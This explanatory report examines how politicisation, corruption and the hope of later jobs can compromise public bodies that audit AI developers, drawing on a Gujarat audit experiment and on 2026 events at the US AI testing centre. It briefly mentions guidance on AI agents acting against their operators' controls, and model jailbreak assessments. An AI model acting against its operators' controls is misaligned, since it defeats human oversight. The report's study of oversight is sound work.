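# Independence of public bodies as AI auditors: politicisation, corruption and the hope of later jobs

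## What makes a public auditor independent, and the three exceptions

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, the auditee, is an outside examination of the firm's models, security or management. Governments began to set up public bodies for this work in 2023. Some test models themselves, and others oversee private firms that do the testing. An auditor is independent when no interest or pressure pulls its findings away from the evidence. An auditor that exaggerates a danger to please a minister fails this standard as badly as one that hides a danger to please a developer.

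The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have such a body. The US testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute at first, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from 2025, and CAISSI since autumn 2026. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models before and after their release. It also relies on agreements with developers, because no statute obliges them to give it access. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises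 the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and, since August 2026, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, give the usual reason for trusting a body of this kind. They call it "likely independent" because the auditee neither selects it nor pays it. In the next sentence they allow for "important exceptions", and name three:

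- Politicisation is the use of political authority over the audit body to change what it examines, concludes or publishes, for reasons other than the evidence.
- Corruption is the abuse of public office for private gain, such as taking a bribe for a favourable finding.
- Hope of later employment works on individual members of staff, who may go easy on a firm because they would like to work there one day.

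That sentence, in an appendix, is nearly all they write about the exceptions. They leave regulatory capture (a public body's lasting bias towards the industry it oversees) to future research.

### Four types of auditor, three steps of an audit

Stein and colleagues compare the public body with three alternatives. Their descriptions are ideal types, drawn from the literature on auditing.

| Type of auditor | Who chooses it | What pulls on its findings | Resources and access |
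|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | The state | Public scrutiny, and the three exceptions | Slow to expand; can insist on access and hold secrets |
| Private auditor appointed by a public body | The public body | Good work earns reappointment; other business with the auditee can interfere | Specialist skills; slow tendering; may need security clearance |
| Private auditor chosen by the auditee | The auditee, which also pays | Leniency earns repeat business | A market that can grow quickly |
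| Internal auditor | The auditee, as employer | Shares the firm's wish to cut costs and release products | Knows the product best |

In older terminology, a first-party audit is done by the company itself, a second-party audit by a party to a contract with it, and a third-party audit by an ostensibly independent outsider. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that the "third-party" label covers very different arrangements. It fits both the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it examines a medical AI tool before sale and a non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. *Outsider Oversight* therefore examines how an auditor gets the work, who pays, and whether the auditor must rotate.

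Different people can also do different parts of an audit. Stein and colleagues distinguish developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. To test whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, somebody has to write the questions and decide what a worrying answer looks like. Somebody has to run the model on the questions, which can take a lot of engineering. And somebody has to read the scores, decide whether more tests are necessary and write the report.

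They base their case for putting public bodies in charge of some audits on what they call criticality. An audit is critical when the product could badly harm outsiders, when nobody understands the risks well, when checking the firm's claims is expensive, and when the information involved is dangerous or secret. For such audits, they argue, independence matters more than speed or cost. In AI, they apply this mainly to "grey-box" and "white-box" tests, which give the auditor partial or full access to a model's inner workings, unlike "black-box" tests, which use only its inputs and outputs. Probing a model's internals for weapons-related abilities, for example, can produce a guide to misuse, which a government can hold more legitimately than a consultancy. Few developers make the most advanced models, so even a slow public body might keep up with the audits. They would leave most governance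 and security audits, and routine benchmarks, to private auditors under public oversight.

The evidence for this scheme is a comparison of nine existing audit regimes: aviation, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All are American except the regime for online platforms, which is European. Public bodies are most involved in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, where criticality is high. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state checks the auditors. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure whether any of the regimes works. They assume that audits are effective when the type of auditor is well matched to the type of risk. The comparison therefore only describes how governments have arranged audits. A regulator deeply involved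 in a dangerous industry would rank the same even if the industry had captured it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The evidence is much better on the narrower point that selection and payment affect what auditors report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. Rules against collusion included a limit of three years in a row for a firm auditing the same plant, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Still, plants that kept the old system reported paying about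 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant (most of the sample) cost roughly 40,000. At that price many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and moved the others to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
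- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again, at the same spots, for a random 20% of the readings. These "backchecks" came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

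Towards the end, the colleges also did backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' measurements with independent ones in both groups, which is rare in studies of auditing.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in boiler smoke, compared with 59% in the backchecks. 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks did. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of auditors' particulate readings still in the range just under the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings.

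Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the difference was due to a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

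A government agency that tests AI models has only part of what worked in Gujarat if the auditee neither chooses nor pays it but nobody repeats its measurements. The evidence that auditors' incentives affect their findings is very strong. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant that had not chosen it. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old system when accuracy pay began, which suggests that pay for accuracy had an effect of its own, but that step was not randomised.

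The auditors under the new system were still private firms, so the experiment compared only two of the four types in the table, the auditor chosen by the auditee and the auditor appointed from outside, and did not test a public body. Gujarat's High Court had introduced private audits because the regulator's own inspections seemed to be failing.

### When the auditee pays indirectly

Many public bodies only partly meet the condition that an auditor take no money from the companies it audits. The FDA charges user fees to the makers of the drugs and devices it reviews, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Stein and colleagues themselves recommend that AI safety institutes and outside auditors draw on both public money and industry fees.

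Under the old Gujarat arrangement, a plant could switch auditors if it disliked a report, whereas a company owes a statutory fee whatever the agency finds. The danger lies more in the industry's collective influence, since an agency that depends on fees has some reason to keep the payers willing and in business. In AI, very few firms would hold that influence. Stein and colleagues assumed six developers in their estimate of market concentration, two of them with a quarter of the market each. If a levy followed market share, each of those two would supply a quarter of the fee income. Gujarat offers no direct test of this either, because the money in the central pool was raised for the study and none came from the plants.

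Two of the three AI bodies also only partly meet the condition that the auditee does not choose its auditor. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to tests of their models before release. None of them can replace the US testing centre with a more lenient government tester, but each could have declined to sign. A centre that wants access to the next model therefore has a reason not to annoy the company that owns it. The same is true of the UK institute. This is only an incentive, and showing that it affects findings would require the equivalent of a backcheck, a second measurement of the same model by people who do not depend on the developer's goodwill.

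### How the three exceptions get around the rule

Somebody has to appoint and pay every auditor. For a public auditor, the government does this instead of the auditee. It picks the head of the agency, sets its budget and can change its instructions. Politicisation means that the government uses these powers to shape findings. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, because the government can favour a firm it likes or hurt one it doesn't.

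Corruption and the hope of a later job give the auditee influence over individual officials. A bribe is a payment from the auditee to an official, made even though the rules forbid paying the agency. A job offer means that the auditee selects and pays the official later. An agency can thus meet both of Stein and colleagues' conditions on paper while its testers meet neither. A bribe from the auditee will nearly always buy leniency. The effect of a hoped-for job is less certain, because a tester might also hope to impress an employer by being sharp.

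### Bias, and other reasons for a wrong finding

A fully independent public body can still reach wrong conclusions. Stein and colleagues treat independence as one of four qualities of an auditor, alongside resources (staff, money, computing power), competence and access to evidence. The AI bodies are already short of resources. The US testing centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the US might need hundreds of employees. Public attention to AI risk affects whether an agency gets that many.

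A shortage of staff or money can be hard to distinguish from bias from the outside, because it often helps the same party. An agency without the staff to run its own tests will rely on the developer's. Raji and colleagues give the example of the FDA, which has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data when assessing medical AI. This may favour the companies even if nobody at the agency is biased towards them. However, more money would help an agency that can't afford the tests, but would do little for one whose superiors don't want the results.

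The Gujarat case partly separates the two. The same audit firm gave different answers under two sets of rules, which lack of skill cannot explain. Lack of money is harder to rule out, because the new system paid nearly twice the going rate, enough to cover the cost of the measurements. Some of the gain in honesty may have come simply from auditors being able to afford the work.

### What is tested, what is concluded, what is released

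Pressure on an auditor can also act at different moments, and it leaves different traces.

Improper influence can affect which tests an auditor runs. Every result may then be correct even though a test that would reveal harm is left out. Raji and colleagues recount that NIST regularly tested commercial face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after outside researchers published their own audit. In the worst cases, the software got the faces of Asian and African American people wrong 100 times as often as those of white men. Raji and colleagues do not suggest that a company had pressured NIST, but readers of the results could not have told whether the omission was deliberate.

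The people who write the tests therefore need watching as much as those who judge them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the company Scale published DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with the US testing centre. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Meta, an AI developer, had bought 49% of Scale the year before. Meta's stake is a reason for the centre to check the benchmark carefully, though it is not evidence that anything is wrong with it.

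The Gujarat backchecks caught pressure on the conclusion, which is the easiest kind to detect, provided someone can repeat the measurement. Repeating a test is harder with an AI model than at a factory chimney, because the second tester needs the same version of the model and the same depth of access. If the model is not yet on sale, only the developer or the government can supply these.

Finally, an agency can test the right things and judge them fairly, but not publish the report. Stein and colleagues leave publication and enforcement out of their three steps for brevity, so their scheme doesn't cover this failure, which is the most visible one at the US testing centre. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on how safely AI systems perform no longer appeared. Critics quoted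 by ABC fear that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry. The lack of publication alone doesn't show whether they are right, because the unpublished findings may be honest or slanted, or may not exist.

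## How a government can steer its own testing body

A government that dislikes its auditor's findings can change the auditor's remit, replace its head, decide what the public sees, give the work to another agency, supervise the auditor more closely or restrict its budget. Governments also do all of these things for ordinary reasons. These six methods affect different steps of an audit, and some are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

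| Means of control | What it reaches | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Developing the test, because it settles which risks nobody tests for | The written remit, but not the topics dropped within it |
| Head | All three steps, through priorities, hiring and approval of reports | The departure, seldom the reason |
| Publication | What readers learn of the audit, not the audit itself | A gap, if they know a report was due |
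| Moving the work | All three steps, and publication as well | The order that moves it, and little afterwards if the new agency works in secret |
| Reporting line | Mostly judgement, because a superior may read drafts | A formal change; an informal one only through leaks |
| Budget | Mostly collecting evidence, which takes engineers and computing power | The sum, not the motive |

The US testing centre has provided examples of nearly all of them since 2025. Journalists learned much of what follows from anonymous officials, so the source of each claim matters.

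### The remit and the 2025 renaming

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and publicly gave his reason. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre was expected to move from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it continued to test models.

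The effect of a remit is easier to see in its details. On its web page, NIST directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" makes it possible to drop a test by calling the danger speculative. The centre is to assess the capabilities of American and foreign systems, but the item on backdoors and hidden malicious behaviour covers only the systems of "adversaries". NIST also wants the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the same small office tests American models and argues against foreign rules for them.

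A government can also steer its testing body by choosing which subjects it tests within its remit. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that when Scale asked which area of national security its first benchmark with the centre should cover, the government chose chemistry. The choice looks sensible, and elected governments are supposed to make such choices. But outsiders know who made it only because a contractor's executive mentioned it in an interview, and nobody has published a list of the subjects the government turned down.

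The second renaming, in autumn 2026, probably means less. President Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), and the centre's new name uses that term.

### Replacing the head

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

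The accounts differ on the rest. In the department's version, which Mitchell reported on 23 April, Burns had not finished joining when the department picked somebody else. A department spokesman announced Fall's selection on the record, praising his "scientific leadership", but it was an unnamed official who said the department had decided to go in another direction, and unnamed sources who said Burns was still joining.

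In the other version, the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* attributes this to The Hill, a Washington newspaper. No official gives that reason on the record in any of these accounts. The two versions differ over whether Burns had taken office, who made the decision and why.

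The reasonable concern about letting people judge their former employer applies poorly to this case. The department presumably knew Burns's career when it chose him, he had also worked at OpenAI, and an agency can handle such a conflict by keeping an official out of decisions about a former employer. If the White House objected to Anthropic in particular, then it let a connection to one auditee help decide who would head an audit body. That would be a clear case of political control over an appointment, but not yet of a biased finding, since nobody can do much to an audit in four days. Any effect on findings would come later, through successors who have seen how quickly they could lose the job.

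Fall had the job for three months. In early May he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding the most advanced AI, in a statement that Axios printed. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed on the record that he was resigning and that Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, would also be the centre's acting director. NDTV noted that the administration did not say why Fall was leaving. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, an unnamed Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April announcement, at least as Mitchell quoted it, called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit.

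SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Fall was the third head the centre had lost in about a year. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but in November ABC News reported that there was still no permanent head. An acting director who also runs all of NIST has little time for one small unit, and he may find it harder than a permanent head would to refuse a request from above. Neither point shows how the staff judged a particular model.

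### Deciding what the public sees

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced the agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By 11 May the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link led first to an error message and later to the centre's home page. This is about the best evidence of control over publication that an outsider can get, because the reporters checked the page themselves, without an informant. The deletion did little to hide the agreements, because Microsoft had published its own announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

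A much larger step followed in June, though the evidence for it is weaker. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that administration officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The pause was to last while agencies carried out an executive order that Trump had signed the week before, but the centre would continue to test models for the government's own use. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Asked about the story, a White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

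On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). The letter does not corroborate the order, because Budd's source for it was the Journal's article. He based his request on competition with China more than on independence. He argued that published findings help American researchers and firms, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe models. His office released the letter on 30 June with a headline asking for publication to "resume".

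Publication did resume, or had never wholly stopped. The centre has since put out:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July;
- a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July, done jointly with the UK AI Security Institute;
- an assessment of the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on 17 September;
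- ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' controls, in October, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA);
- a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

ABC News's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. The centre has published no evaluation devoted to an American model since June, but there was a similar gap before then. On NIST's list of the centre's news, every evaluation of a named model between the 2025 renaming and the reported order covers a DeepSeek model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the same period, also covers a Chinese model. The list does include a pre-release model test that the centre carried out with its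 UK counterpart, but that was when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute.

The order, if it existed as the Journal described, left surprisingly little trace in the public record. The pause may have ended within weeks, or it may never have applied to Chinese models. No official has explained this, and outsiders cannot know how many reports on American models the centre would otherwise have published.

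When a testing body doesn't publish its findings, the company it tested can describe them instead. In *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, Mitchell (2026) recalls that the Commerce Department placed export controls on new Anthropic models and lifted them after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This may be an accurate account of the testers' views, but NIST's list has no assessment to check it against, and companies seldom volunteer testers' less flattering remarks.

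The administration has also withheld documents about how the tests will work. Trump's June order called for a framework under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had 90 days. In early October the framework was still secret, and two Democratic senators wrote to ask how much influence the industry had over it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office then refused in a letter to produce key documents, according to The Information, which had seen the letter (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether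 the rules for testing favour the developers, even if the government later publishes every score.

### Giving the work to another agency

The June order, Executive Order 14409, also changed who does the testing. Budd says it directs the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA to build a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Those agencies also decide how capable a model must be to fall under the scheme, and the NSA director decides when to share an assessment with developers and researchers. Budd does not list the testing centre among the agencies involved.

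Executive orders are public, so all of this is on the record, but the motive is not. According to Gizmodo, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and according to PYMNTS did not name the centre among the agencies involved.

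Rivalry within the government may explain as much of this as any wish to control findings. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash that same June between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who each lead a part of the government with its own claim to a role in AI security. The NSA's expertise in hacking is also a reason to involve it in tests of hacking ability. The centre kept some of its work, and wrote the October guidance with the NSA and CISA.

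Whatever the motive, a transfer can undo safeguards without repealing them. If Congress gave the centre a duty to publish and protected its director from dismissal at will, a president could still make both safeguards almost worthless by moving the important tests to a classified programme. The objection in Congress was limited at that point. In his letter, Budd accepted the NSA's role and asked that the centre continue alongside it.

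### Bringing the centre closer to the White House

The centre formally answers to the Commerce Department, but White House officials seem to have helped run it since the spring. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), The Information reported on 12 October that the administration would move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information cited an unnamed White House official for the plan. An unnamed senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre.

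Six months earlier was April, when Burns arrived and left. If the Commerce official was right, Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre, with the Commerce Secretary's consent, when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials of the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions. The October report differs in that it concerns three people changing offices, not an informal duty to report. But the sources across both reports, who also include a White House official and a senior Commerce official, all describe closer White House involvement in the centre. It is reasonable to believe that this happened in 2026, though the exact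 terms remain unknown.

A formal transfer produces a dated document and a superior whom Congress can question. Under an informal arrangement, a White House official can ask to see a draft or suggest a gentler summary without changing the organisation chart. Such a request would affect how the results are judged, and outsiders would see only the finished report unless a member of staff talked. None of the sources in these reports describes a request like this.

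### The budget

The centre's $10 million a year limits how many models it can test and how deeply. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the UK institute's government funding at £360 million, evidently over several years. A shortage of money also pushes an auditor to work with partners. In FedScoop's account of the chemistry benchmark, for example, Scale contributed the capacity to build high-quality tests and the government contributed its knowledge of the risks.

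A small budget alone is weak evidence that a government is steering its testing body, because legislatures underfund many agencies that no minister wants to silence. Stronger evidence would be a cut after an unwelcome report or an increase after a welcome one, and there is no sign of either here.

The hope of more money could also influence the centre. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump might bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. OpenAI, one of the developers the centre tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may simply want a competent tester, but an auditor that owes a larger budget to the president's favour, or to lobbying by a company it audits, has a reason to please whoever helped it get the money.

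### The case for closer control

Some test results are dangerous to publish. A detailed report on how a model finds security flaws could help attackers, especially when only a few organisations have the model and everyone else is still patching. This could justify part of the pattern in the centre's publications. Anyone can download and test the GLM models, so a report on them reveals little new, whereas a report on an unreleased American model may show a foreign government what the model can do before its release.

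Security concerns are a better reason to withhold details than to publish nothing. The Star reports that the UK institute, the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Evidently a government can publish something useful about even a very capable hacking model. If American officials thought a full report too risky, they could have published a summary or waited until developers had fixed the flaws.

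A second argument is that elected leaders should have the last word on questions of value, such as whether a country should worry more about chemical weapons or software flaws, and how much delay a new product is worth. Voters elect a president and can remove one, but they do not elect the staff of a testing centre. By contrast, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press of the hope that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts can carry out policy in the way that best serves the public. The two views are compatible if politicians choose the questions and experts answer them. A minister may decide that the centre should test for chemical weapons first, but whether a model can help make them is a factual question for the experts.

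Democratic accountability also depends on voters knowing what their leaders did. An executive order or a public renaming lets them know, but an unexplained dismissal, an informal reporting line or a secret framework does not, unless somebody leaks the details. Another danger is that closeness to politicians can bring closeness to industry. A developer cannot choose its government tester, but it can lobby the White House, so the senators' question about the framework was fair. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy group, counts the administration's susceptibility to outside interests among the reasons to doubt its capacity to oversee AI risks.

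The last, practical argument is that even an honest tester is of little use if nobody in power listens to it. According to The Information's White House source, coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. That is plausible, given how much of the work had moved to other agencies by the summer. The centre's budget, as reported in November, was still $10 million.

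### Findings withheld and findings altered

Showing that someone altered a finding would require a draft that differs from the published version, testimony from a tester, or a second measurement that disagrees. No account of the centre up to early December 2026 contains any of these. Even the critics in the Associated Press report do not say that anyone has altered a finding.

The reports that were published give some reassurance, but it is limited. When the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, the administration was arguing internally over whether to restrict Chinese models, SAN reported, so bad news about them would have been useful to some officials. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is mixed. The testers found that the model's safeguards allowed help with building cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American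 models they compared it with. They also found that it was possibly harder to hijack or "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring its safeguards) than the other Chinese open-weight models they had tested. They judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with an OpenAI model from six months earlier. The finding on capability is weak evidence of independence, because a strong Chinese model helps the case for restrictions. The finding on hijacking is slightly better evidence, because it doesn't help anyone who wants to call the model unsafe.

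The Kimi K3 assessment had a different kind of protection because the UK institute and the centre carried it out jointly, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An American official who wanted to change the conclusion would have had to persuade the British testers or risk a public disagreement. This was still a single evaluation, so it offered weaker protection than the independent second measurements that exposed the auditors in Gujarat.

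Both of these reports concern Chinese companies. The centre's findings on American models are mostly not public, so changes to them would be the hardest to detect. Undue leniency is also more likely to stay hidden than undue harshness, because a developer that receives an unfairly harsh finding can complain in public and offer its own evidence, while one that receives an unfairly lenient finding has an incentive to keep quiet.

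## How public attention to a risk changes an auditor's judgement

Public salience is the importance the public attaches to a risk at a given time. It affects how much money and authority a public auditor gets and how closely politicians watch its findings.

Stein and colleagues focus mainly on how public attention affects an auditor's money and authority. They argue that a public body's mandate to audit an industry may strengthen if the public worries about the industry's risks and may weaken if it doesn't. In their case study of cybersecurity at nuclear plants, high public attention allows the government to build up staff and skills, and they expect the same in AI. They cite Karthik Ramanna, who studies the politics of accounting rules, for the link between public attention and a public body's mandate.

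Public attention also gives ministers a reason to want a particular audit result, or none at all. A minister can ignore a test of radio equipment, but a test of an AI model in the headlines may embarrass the government or help it. For example, the reported order to the US testing centre to pause its public reports came in June 2026, when concern about misuse of powerful models was growing. Public alarm can therefore make an auditor less independent even when it also leaves the auditor better equipped.

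### When few people are watching

Ramanna, in *Political Standards*, calls accounting a "thin political market". In such a market, the few people who understand a rule also stand to gain or lose money from it, and almost nobody else takes part. In a 2015 lecture, *Thin Political Markets in Accounting and Beyond*, he estimated that between five and fifty people truly understand any given accounting issue. They learn by doing the deals that the rules cover, so an academic or an official can't easily catch up by reading.

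Small groups with a lot at stake often face a large public with little at stake per person, and Ramanna thinks scholars are too quick to infer capture from this. On healthcare or pensions, politicians and journalists gain by speaking for the public because people care about the subject, but accounting is too dull for them to gain in this way.

His main example is China's move towards international accounting standards. Chinese manufacturers wanted accounts that would help them defend themselves in foreign lawsuits over "dumping", or selling below cost. But an existing standard would have required state-controlled companies to disclose their dealings with one another, which they said would take thousands of pages. The international standards board was eager to win China over because the United States was holding back, so it changed the disclosure rule for state-controlled companies worldwide.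 This example is about writing a rule, so the nearest equivalent in an AI audit is developing the test.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues more generally that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (*Business Power and Democratic Politics*, 2012, a chapter of his book on what he calls quiet politics). Politics is quiet when the public pays little attention, and *Quiet Politics and the power of business* describes business as highly influential then. Much of that influence depends on deference to expertise. A government hands a technical question to a committee, many of whose members work for the companies concerned or owe their seats to them, and nobody outside objects.

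Culpepper's claim implies that AI developers will have most influence over the parts of an audit that never reach the news, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task or how testers grade a half-correct answer, even though these details can decide the result. If a scandal draws public attention to the whole audit, developers should lose some of that influence. Ramanna is less hopeful. He doubts that new agencies or occasional bursts of media attention can fix a thin political market, because the necessary knowledge stays in the industry after the attention fades. He would rather change how business leaders understand their duties when they help to write rules.

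Experts who work outside the companies may be less scarce in AI testing than in accounting. Of the eleven auditing experts who answered Stein and colleagues' questions about staffing, only three worked for AI developers. The others worked at regulators, universities and non-profits. The sample is small and includes only people the researchers approached, so it may not represent the field, but it shows that some of the expertise is outside the companies.

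### When people care but cannot check

Public attention helps less when the subject is hard to understand. Gormley (1983), in *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, distinguished citizen groups from officials who speak for consumers, such as a state attorney general, and expected the citizen groups to be effective on technically simple issues. Later researchers have used his pairing of salience and technical complexity to study who takes part in other kinds of policymaking. Neshkova (2014), in *Salience and Complexity in Supranational Policymaking*, applied it to 60 legislative proposals from the European Commission, and *Salience, complexity and state resistance to federal mandates* (2015) applied it to American states that resist federal laws.

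When few people care about an audit of an advanced AI model, the developer and the testers settle everything between them. Public attention puts pressure mostly on the final judgement, because the audit is too complex for the public to examine. A citizen group can demand to know why a model passed, but it will struggle to tell whether the testers tried hard enough to make it misbehave, so the choice of tests gets little more scrutiny than before. Officials with their own technical staff could examine more of the work.

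Daniel Carpenter, who has studied the FDA, argues in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that a regulator guards its reputation for protecting consumers because it brings public support, freedom from political attack and good recruits. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, helped it to gain wider powers in 1962. An approval is hard to take back, so the regulator has a reason to wait and learn more, while the company and patient groups press it to hurry.

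Carpenter writes the harm that a regulator observes during its review as

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the product's true rate of harm, σ is the noisiness of the trials and z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance t. The average harm observed by time t therefore differs from the true rate by an error of typical size σ/√t. To halve the error, the regulator has to wait four times as long. It stops and approves only when the benefit of approval outweighs both the risk to its reputation and the value of what it could still learn.

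In the model, companies that submit many products get approval faster and are more likely to get it, even if their safety record is below average, because the regulator is less uncertain about them. This makes capture harder to identify, since a quick pass for a large AI developer whose models the testers have examined several times could be explained equally well by lower uncertainty or by favouritism.

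When outsiders can't judge the quality of an audit, they judge the auditor by what they can see, such as a late report, an angry developer or a disaster after a pass. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that the FDA's main penalty for missing a deadline is criticism from investors, financial analysts, patient groups and others (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008). An auditor in this position has the strongest reason to avoid whichever mistakes outsiders can see, so Carpenter's theory does not predict that more attention always makes auditors stricter.

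### How the cost of a mistake moves the threshold

A small example with invented numbers makes the last point exact. An auditor has to pass or fail a model, and the evidence puts the probability that the model is dangerous at p. If the auditor fails a safe model, the false alarm costs the auditor F, perhaps in complaints from the developer and a hostile minister. If it passes a dangerous one, the missed danger costs it M, perhaps in hearings and dismissals. An auditor who weighs only its own costs expects to lose pM by passing the model and (1 − p)F by failing it. It passes the model when the first amount is smaller, which means when

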